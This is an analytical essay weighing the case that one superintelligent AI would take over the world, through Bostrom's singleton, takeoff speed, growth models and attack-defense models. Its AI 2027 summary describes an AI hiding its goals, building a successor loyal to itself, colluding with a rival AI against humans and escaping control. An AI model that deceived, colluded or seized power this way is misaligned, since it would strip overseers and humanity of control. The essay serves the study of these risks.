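# Weaknesses in the argument that one superintelligent AI would come to dominate the world

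## What a singleton is, and the argument that one AI would become one

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the final decisions and can fend off any threat to its position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in remarks published in 2002. It is now associated with artificial intelligence, where people tend to use it more narrowly to mean a single AI system in control of the world. Many accounts of the future after superintelligence largely assume this outcome. In these accounts, an AI becomes much more intelligent than people and pulls ahead of every competitor, and from then on its goals determine what happens.

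This expectation rests on several largely separate claims about the speed of AI progress, war, economic growth, bargaining, and what an AI would want. Someone can accept some of them and reject the rest, so it helps to assess each one separately.

### Bostrom's terms

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes human beings in virtually every domain of interest, so a chess engine does not qualify, however well it plays. The definition does not imply that there will be only one superintelligence, or that a superintelligence has to be one mind. Bostrom allows for a collective superintelligence made up of a great many human-like minds, which he thinks might be enormously productive but still poor at strategy.

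The main text on the meaning of "singleton" is Bostrom's short paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which a philosophy journal printed the following year. He describes "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" with two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. This definition is strict enough that a government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach.

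Otherwise the concept is very loose. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, Bostrom would count the shared values and the people who hold them as an "agency", and therefore as a singleton. He says the same of a moral code that spreads because its followers favor other followers, though neither case involves a ruler. A singleton may also contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might confine itself to a few background tasks, such as guaranteeing security, so that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. In Bostrom's view, all these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

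Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely true than not. Part of his evidence is the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Someone could accept that evidence and expect a world federation a few centuries from now, with no AI in charge. A singleton could therefore be likely even if rule by one AI is not, and arguments that a singleton will form give only limited support to the claim that one AI will rule.

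The last term is decisive strategic advantage. In Bostrom's book, an AI project has one when it is so far ahead, in technology and in other respects, that it could achieve "complete world domination". A project could have this ability without a singleton ever coming about. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the victor might have to be safe from later attacks as well as present ones. An AI could therefore destroy civilization, and itself, without ever having had a decisive strategic advantage.

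### The argument in five premises

Bostrom does not set his case out as a list. Put in order, and widened to take in versions that other people have defended, it runs like this:

1. One AI system gets ahead of all the others.
2. Its lead grows, or is already large enough, for it to disable or outgrow every rival.
3. Failing that, the rival AIs merge or act as one.
4. A system able to dominate the world would choose to.
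5. Its control would last.

Bostrom argues that whether any system gets ahead depends on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will have an overwhelming lead. A takeoff of intermediate length could produce either outcome. To estimate realistic gaps between projects, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to acquire, including the fission bomb, satellite launches and the intercontinental missile. The slower superpower trailed by very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Six cases from one rivalry are a small sample, but these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter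 than a slow one, which shows how much the premise depends on speed.

Bostrom gives an example of how a modest lead can still turn into a large one. Suppose the takeoff lasts twelve months. The system takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12. Its nearest rival, which began in month 6, reaches the crossover in month 15 and finishes in month 18. The lead stays at six months throughout, but a six-month lead means a far larger gap in capability at the end of the process than at the beginning. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable its competitors for good.

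The example assumes that the rival does not speed up by copying. Bostrom acknowledges that imitation works against leaders, but he suggests it might stop doing so because a follower that has dropped too far behind may be unable to absorb the leader's advances, and because an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. He grants that leaks and other ordinary problems of human organizations would hold a project back for as long as humans run it. The researcher Katja Grace raised another difficulty in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. That suggests the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace, so it is not obvious where a large early lead would come from.

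The third premise covers the case in which no AI gets far ahead of the others. Several superintelligences of similar strength might agree to replace themselves with one agent that pursues a blend of their goals, or might cooperate so closely that they effectively act as one. Unlike the first two premises, this one doesn't depend on there being a leader.

Would a system that could take over actually do it? Bostrom's test case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have been in a position to achieve a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Washington instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and Stalin refused. Bostrom lists what holds human organizations back in such a position and asks whether the same things would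 restrain an AI:

- Most resources have diminishing returns for people and states. A state will not stake all its territory on a ten percent chance of having ten times as much. An agent that valued each unit of territory equally would be exactly indifferent to that bet, and would take it at slightly better odds.
- People follow moral rules, play social roles or settle for good enough. An AI need not.
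- Revolutions often disappoint those who start them, which makes people cautious. A superintelligence might see the likely outcome more clearly.
- Conspirators have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. A single unified agent has no such worry.
- Conquest is expensive in lives and money, but with a great enough technological lead it might cost very little.

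Bostrom presents these as reasons an AI might lack human inhibitions. He concludes that a takeover becomes more likely, which is weaker than the premise people usually rely on, that the AI "would choose to" take over. The point about conspirators also assumes that the AI is one agent rather than many.

Bostrom writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges. The premise that a singleton would be permanent can look stronger than it is, because a singleton by definition has the power to prevent any threat. Anyone who grants that an AI has become one has therefore already granted much of its durability. The main task is to show that an AI that had won would have that power, including over its own copies and successors.

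None of the five premises implies that a singleton would be good. How likely one is and how desirable it would be are separate questions, and Bostrom himself says singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races, but a bad one would bring down all of civilization, with no neighboring state left to overtake it or receive its refugees.

### What each route requires

There are four ways in which one AI might end up in control, and they draw on different premises.

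| Route | 1. One system gets ahead | 2. The lead is enough | 3. Rivals unite | 4. It chooses to dominate | 5. Control lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Needed | Needed: it must be able to disable every rival | Not needed | Needed in full: it must be willing to strike | Needed |
| Growth | Needed | Needed: the lead must keep widening | Not needed | Needed in a mild form: it keeps growing and does not share | Needed |
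| Merging | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed in a different form: each party prefers union to independence | Needed: the bargain must hold |
| Many copies of one system | Needed: one model does most of the world's AI work | Needed: other models stay marginal | Needed among the copies themselves | Needed | Needed: the copies must not drift apart |

An attack requires superiority only briefly, but the superiority has to be extreme, because a single surviving rival able to retaliate could defeat it. Growth can start from a much smaller advantage, but it has to continue for years without others catching up. People most often overlook the route through copies, because when a company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of one model, it seems natural to call them "the AI" and assume they share one will. The copies might not act together, just as rival systems might not merge, though their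 common origin presumably makes acting together easier.

The table also shows why no single objection settles the matter. Suppose someone gives premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 a 70 percent chance each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold. The chance that a leader takes over and stays in power is then 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24 percent, which is much lower than people often imply when they tell the story. If the same person also sees a 50 percent chance of merging in the cases where no leader breaks away, the total rises to about 37 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole, and that proving leads never last would not rule out merging.

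### Three claims about who holds power

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between three predictions. The first is that many separate AIs will collectively hold power over the world, with none of them supreme. The second is that one AI will hold that power. The third is that one country or company will hold it through AI that it controls.

Many AIs could hold power without any one of them dominating the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, and the camp that expects humanity to lose control includes people who disagree about how it would happen. Some imagine a single system that cooperates for a while and then suddenly takes over. Others imagine people gradually handing over economic, political and social functions to many different systems, until they can no longer take control back. That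 gradual loss of control does not require any one system or country to come out ahead.

Rule by one AI would leave other AIs as powerless as humans, and it would not necessarily be a victory for the country that built the ruling AI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilize civilization without being able to reliably shift the geopolitical order in one side's favor.

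A country that dominates through AI does not thereby hand power to an AI. Its officials would still give the orders, possibly to thousands of different systems from several suppliers. Amadori and colleagues say that what they call the dominance doctrine differs from the fear of extinction on this point, because its believers assume that whoever builds a superintelligence will be able to keep it under control.

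Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could exist without any one AI being in charge. In a 2007 talk, parts of which a member of Grace's reading group transcribed, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro hoped for a large ecology of AIs and humans under a constitution that all of them had an interest in enforcing. If the enforcement worked well enough, that constitution would count as a singleton.

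The distinction matters because the best-known advocates defend different claims. Bostrom defends rule by one AI as a serious possibility, and a likely one if takeoff is fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gains in AI to spread among many developers. The others Amadori and colleagues quote are mostly talking about nations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable advantage. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors compare a nation that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

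Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calculated in Grace's reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and that at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast jumps in capability could be decisive, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), objects that nobody controls the world by intelligence alone. Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but building one took a vast government project, and President Truman decided how to use it. Lee expects billions of AIs with a variety of goals.

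Mateusz doubts that even a large advantage would let the United States impose its will on China, and cites American failures against much weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

An objection to one of the three claims may be weak against another. Mateusz's examples count against a country that wants to win without doing more harm than it finds morally acceptable, but an AI with no such scruples would not face the same limit. Lee's point about factories and manpower is stronger against an AI on its own, which starts with neither, than against a great power, which already has plenty of both.

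### The single AI in a recent scenario

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is the most widely discussed recent version of the story. It is a month-by-month forecast with two endings, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. When it was published, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to become as capable as people across the board, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

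The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking roughly fifty times faster than a human, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 has goals of its own and hides them. In one ending, OpenBrain continues development, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. About 400,000 copies of Agent-5, linked by a shared memory, then work as a "near-perfect hive mind" and win over the government through skilled lobbying and good advice. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control.

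AI 2027 therefore assumes that one AI gets ahead, and it very nearly assumes that the AI's copies act as one. It does give some grounds for their unity: individual copies of Agent-4 don't care about being shut down, because that happens to them all the time, while the collective does try to preserve itself. But it also describes how OpenBrain's staff begin to say "Agent-4 did this" when they mean the whole collective, and the narration does the same. This way of speaking partly takes the place of an argument for a large empirical claim, that hundreds of thousands of agents would pursue one plan without falling out.

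The last step is more surprising, because Agent-5 makes a deal with its main rival instead of disabling or outgrowing it. The rival is DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, which is weaker and has somewhat different goals. The two AIs conspire against the humans by designing a new superintelligence to carry out a compromise between them. They let it replace them both, and each side checks that the other has really made the switch. So the scenario that many people would cite as an example of a runaway leader reaches a single AI through a merger. The other American companies' AIs have no part in the deal, even though those companies together have 50 percent of the world's AI computing power in the summer of 2027, compared with OpenBrain's 20 percent.

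A later scenario from the same group, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), loosens that assumption. Its author, Steven, notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and supposes that two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month. In this version, Agent-4 escapes and allies with the Chinese system, but the two put their chance of a successful takeover at only about 10 percent. They negotiate with Elara-3, an aligned American AI, and the three divide the universe beyond Earth. Half goes to the Chinese AI and a quarter each to Agent-4 and Elara-3, which acts on behalf of the United States and its allies. To enforce the terms, they build another system, Consensus-1, which comes to run on most of the world's AI chips. Commenting on the piece, Kokotajlo admits he had not thought carefully before about two misaligned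 AIs cooperating in such circumstances.

It is hard to say whether this second story ends with a singleton. Consensus-1 polices everyone and has no equal, so it probably is one by Bostrom's definition. But it arbitrates among powers that keep their own goals and shares, which is very different from one AI getting everything it wants.

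## Whether a head start in self-improvement grows into dominance

In Bostrom's example of a takeoff, the leader stays six months ahead from start to finish. How much this lead matters depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvement. If this process is fast enough, a lead of a few months could mean having a system that rivals can't compete with. A head start may matter little more than it does in other industries if the process is slow or if rivals can copy the results.

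### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in one AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to compound interest. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 in three years if its owner spends the payments, but the total grows exponentially if the owner uses them to buy more bonds. People have accumulated knowledge and tools for thousands of years while their brains stayed roughly the same. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms for thinking would use its gains to improve the thinking that produced them.

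Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to run out almost at once or to explode. It ran out with Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stalled. He compared the difference to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones but keeps growing if it leads to 1.0006. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. As evidence that returns hold up for a long time, he pointed out that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Hanson replied that this was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. The comparison is also evidence about evolution, which may be a poor guide to engineering.

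None of this explains why a single AI would undergo an intelligence explosion and leave the others behind. Yudkowsky argued that improvements would stay with the project that made them. AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that a discovery in one was of little direct use to another. Even two copies of the same program would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, and would then need a special language to exchange what they had learned. He granted that more sophisticated AIs might overcome these barriers, but thought that any AI able to do so could probably also do AI research, and by then the takeoff would have begun.

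Hanson had already pointed to a discouraging case from the history of computing near the start of the debate. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a team to build them. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project was an excellent candidate for runaway self-improvement, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the example missed the point, because Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains of the people who used them.

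Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or buy parts from each other. He thought leaks and shared standards had made the farming and industrial transitions less unequal than earlier ones, and expected the same of AI.

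### How their predictions turned out

Later developments favored Hanson on the most important question here, whether improvements spread. He had expected AI designs to converge, as designs in other industries have. Most developers did settle on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, so a better way of training transformers can help any company that learns of it.

It is debatable how far this vindicates him. Engineers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only if the models share a starting point, and companies have mostly trained their large models from scratch. What a model has learned is therefore harder to transfer than the methods used to build it, although a developer can train one model on another's output. For a race between companies, the spread of methods probably matters more, because a follower that knows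 how the leader did something can do it too, though this takes some computing power and some months.

Hanson's view of hardware has also held up better. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as formidable as a human one. Progress has instead required enormous computing power, which is expensive, hard to hide, and owned by several competing companies. In Yudkowsky's defense, researchers may have used so much hardware because they lacked better ideas, and a superintelligence might find far more efficient algorithms. That possibility is hard to dismiss, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

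Yudkowsky was right about other things. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky considered it hopeless, and systems that learn have since far outperformed it. Hanson also thought computer emulations of human brains would probably arrive before other human-level AI, but brain emulation still looks distant. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI that did biology research as well as a person but could not learn other jobs, and today's general-purpose models fit that view fairly well.

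The evidence is mixed on how much an AI needs the knowledge that people have accumulated. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his side. But language models, which are far more general, learn from much of what people have written.

Yudkowsky also named some outcomes that would count against his view. In one, programmers bring an AI to human level and then somewhat beyond, with little self-modification by the AI, and it keeps improving smoothly rather than explosively. AI development so far looks rather like the early part of that scenario, but this doesn't settle the matter, because AI systems are still worse than people at some things and their share of AI research is rising quickly.

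### What a growth equation implies for a lead

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is the capability of an AI system, t is time, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent p measures how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same process as the leader, a fixed number of months later, and neither copies nor attacks the other. Their ratio at any moment is then the leader's capability now divided by its capability that many months ago. There are three cases:

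- **If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1.** With p equal to one half, for example, capability grows with the square of time. A leader that started from almost nothing and is three months ahead has 1.8 times its rival's capability in month 12, and 1.2 times in month 36.
- **If p is exactly 1, the ratio stays constant.** Growth is exponential, and each side doubles as often as the other.
- **If p is above 1, the ratio diverges.** Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and on paper the leader reaches infinity on a particular date, when its rival is still finite.

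In the second case, the size of the advantage depends on how many times capability doubles during the lead. If the lead is three months and capability doubles every six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. The ratio is 8 if capability doubles every month and about 8,000 if it doubles every week. At a constant doubling time, the ratio never grows, but it can be very large even when the lead is short. If an AI company's research suddenly sped up, the ratio would also grow until its rival reached the same stage.

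Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these ratios depend on how one measures capability. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A leader's ratio could therefore stay constant on one scale and shrink towards 1 on another for the same events. The absolute gap can also change differently from the ratio. In the example with p equal to one half, the gap more than triples between months 12 and 36.

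A follower three months behind will have the leader's present abilities in three months, however those abilities are measured. Dominance depends on whether the leader can do something decisive in that time with abilities its rival does not yet have.

Ord also questions whether runaway growth with p above 1 could last. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real AI has to finish a round of work before the next system can benefit from it. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so capability can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each round adds.

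Self-improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough. In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real rounds could keep getting shorter like this. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from human researchers, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off near some limit.

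If two competitors followed that path, the leader's relative advantage would widen while growth accelerated, hold steady during the fast exponential growth, and shrink as the leader leveled off and its rival caught up. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap to a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But the advantage might be temporary, in which case the leader would have to use it before it faded.

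### How fast the loop would have to run

For a lead to become overwhelming through self-improvement, capability has to double in much less time than the lead lasts. A thousandfold advantage takes about ten doublings, so with a three-month lead, each doubling would have to take about nine days. Hanson wrote in 2008 that his main difficulty with Yudkowsky's story was its timescale, which was so much shorter than the time by which one team leads another.

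Several things make it difficult for a head start in self-improvement to grow into dominance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that training a large model can take three months or more, so a leader with a three-month lead might be only one full training run ahead. Manufacturing new chips and building data centers takes even longer. A large language model also thinks far more slowly than its processor runs, because it needs billions of operations to produce one word. This weakens the case for the great advantage Yudkowsky expected from computers that perform two billion steps a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times.

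Adding resources also tends to bring smaller and smaller gains. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ord estimated that each halving of a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. This relationship has held over a very wide range. A leader that relied on scale alone would need vast new resources for each improvement, and its rivals would have time to respond while it acquired them.

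These reasons assume that future AI will improve in roughly the way today's companies improve it, which may be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and that more efficient training would produce an equally capable model sooner. An AI might also learn continuously from its own work, as people do, so improvement wouldn't have to wait for a new model. An agent can already rewrite the software around a model in seconds. Ord expects the gains from such rewriting to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, but nobody knows how large they could be.

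Long training runs make a decisive lead less likely but don't rule it out, because a single round could bring a very large improvement. The doubling time depends on both how long each generation takes and how much it adds, so a system that became a thousand times more capable in one three-month round would meet the condition. Recent experience gives little reason to expect a jump of that size.

### Thorstad's objections to fast growth

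The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the growth assumptions more generally. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five objections to the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad first argues that growth this fast, sustained for this long, is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the human population would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad finds the evidence for an AI explosion far too weak. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.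 Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of a field is weak evidence of how the field will progress once researchers have made the easy discoveries.

This is a fair criticism of Chalmers and of much of the 2008 debate, but the argument for one dominant AI depends on a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. The leader only has to be far enough ahead of its rivals, for long enough, to disable or outgrow them, even if it is never as far above people as people are above mice.

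Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because the industry spent far more money and employed far more people. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same trend, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

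He is probably right that research problems get harder, but that doesn't settle whether progress will slow down. Chips kept improving exponentially because the number of researchers rose fast enough to compensate. In recursive self-improvement, progress supplies the extra researchers, since a more efficient AI can run as more copies. Progress accelerates if this workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if it doesn't. Finding out which will happen requires measuring both rates.

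The third objection is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up progress. If a tenth of a process can't be made faster, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. This is a strong objection to growth without limit, but a weaker one to a large, limited speed-up. A company with a three-month lead over its rival, running at ten times today's pace throughout, would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time.

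Physical limits will also stop growth at some point. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. A leader could still become dangerous before reaching a limit far above human ability, but a lower limit would give followers a chance to catch up while the leader was stuck.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. Ord's point about measurement weakens this objection more than the others, at least for chess and Go. A linear rise in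 Elo is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and it isn't clear which measure better predicts how well an AI would do AI research.

Together, the objections make endless acceleration implausible. They do much less to rule out a burst of progress lasting a year or two, which might be enough for one AI to take over.

### The 2026 case for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues make the strongest current case for an intelligence explosion, which they define as an acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software improvements, which a company can use in its own research almost immediately.

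Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that allowed up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. They say the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

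They then ask whether this workforce would overcome diminishing returns. The answer depends on a ratio called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1, as with p. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures and get an exponent of 1.39 in the growth equation. With that exponent, if the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

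If a follower is three months behind, the same calculation implies that the leader's software would be about 1.5 times as good as the follower's in month 3, 2.5 times in month 12, about 10 times in month 17 and 35 times in month 18. The advantage is moderate for most of that period and becomes very large only near the end, where the equation is least reliable.

The estimates behind the exponent are also uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent ranges extend below 1, so the data are compatible with progress that slows down. The data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from that growth. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the estimates could also err in the other direction because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

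Their average also implies that ten times as many researchers would make about 25 times as much progress, although they list duplicated effort as a reason to expect less than ten times. Economists usually assume that progress rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers. If progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If their figure for how quickly ideas become harder to find stays the same instead, the exponent falls to just below 1 and the acceleration disappears.

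The calculation also leaves out other bottlenecks. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether it does. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and they say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. Ord, interviewed by Wiblin (2026), thought that self-improvement probably would not set off an explosion, but he stressed the "probably". Both positions seem reasonable on this evidence, and a short, steep acceleration cannot be ruled out.

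However, an explosion would not necessarily favor one AI over the others. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, but also say the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. Their growth model includes only one developer. If several companies automated their research within months of each other, all could accelerate, and each could gain from the others' published, leaked or stolen results.

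Computing power also matters, because the amount of AI labor a company can use depends on its software's efficiency multiplied by its computing power. In month 12 of the calculation above, a follower could therefore run as large an AI workforce as the leader if it had two and a half times as many chips. By month 18, it would need 35 times as many. Even with an equally large workforce, the follower might lack abilities that no number of weaker systems can replace. A modest lead is most likely to become decisive if the leader has as much computing power as its rivals, keeps its methods secret, and gets through the steepest part of the acceleration before anyone can copy or stop it.

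## Whether the first superintelligence could disable its rivals: models of attack and defence

To take over by force, the leading AI has to disable all its rivals before they catch up. Its chances depend on how long attack and defence take to prepare and how many rivals it has. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this contest in a draft paper on the "polarity problem". This is their term for the question of how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists.

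### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The simplest version has two AIs, a leader and a follower, and four lengths of time:

- T, the takeoff time, runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- L, the lag, is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
- A, the attack time, is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
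- D, the defense time, is how long the follower needs to plan a defense and put it in place.

An attack permanently disables a follower that has no defense in place, and always fails against one that has. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader strikes at time T + A, and the follower's defense is ready at L + T + D. The leader therefore wins if

T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves

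A < L + D

Suppose the follower finishes its takeoff three months after the leader, an attack takes four months to prepare and a defense takes two. The leader strikes four months after its own takeoff ends, one month before the follower's defense is ready. If the attack took six months to prepare, it would fail because the defense would already be in place.

Written as A − D < L, the condition requires the lead to be longer than the extra time that attacking takes compared with defending. If attacking is as quick as defending, a lead of one day is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which slowing both attack and defence helps the follower. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lead of 51, the leader just wins. If scarce resources make attack and defence each take half as long again, the leader needs a lead of more than 75, so it loses. Conversely, a short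 lead is more useful if AIs plan and act very quickly, unless the lead shrinks as well.

Takeoff time, which is so important to Bostrom's argument, cancels out here only because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. If the leader's takeoff lasts T₁ and the follower's lasts T₂, the condition becomes A < L + D + (T₂ − T₁). A follower that starts three months late but finishes takeoff two months faster, perhaps by copying the leader's methods, is in effect only one month behind.

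The model also leaves out relative strength. In Bostrom's example, the leader's advantage in capability becomes much larger late in the takeoff, but in the model that gap doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds. A faster takeoff could still matter indirectly, by producing an AI that needs less time to attack.

A bigger weakness is that the model has the follower do nothing to defend itself until its own takeoff is over, so the leader always wins if the lag is longer than the attack time. In practice, engineers and less capable AIs could secure a company's computers well in advance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend this kind of head start, but they treat it as a shorter defense time. A good enough defense that was already in place would stop the leader however long the lag was, though it would be hard to know whether a defense built by people and weaker AIs was good enough.

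### From orderings to probabilities

Nobody knows how long these attacks and defenses would take. It is easier to guess which of the three times would be longest, and there are only six possible orders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give example probabilities for someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defense to take days:

| Order, longest first | Does the leader win? | Example probability |
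|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | Yes | 70% |
| Lag, defense, attack | Yes | 20% |
| Defense, attack, lag | Yes | 1% |
| Defense, lag, attack | Yes | 1% |
| Attack, lag, defense | Depends on the exact times | 4% |
| Attack, defense, lag | Depends on the exact times | 4% |

The leader is sure to win in the first four rows, because either the lag or the defense time alone is longer than the attack time. The probabilities of those rows add up to 92 percent. This is a lower bound on the chance of a unipolar outcome, since the leader might also win in the other two rows.

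Of the figure's 92 points, 90 come from rows in which the lag is longest, so it mostly reflects the assumption that a superintelligence could disable its rival within days. Someone who thought there was an 80 percent chance that attack would take longest could conclude only that the true chance is at least 20 percent.

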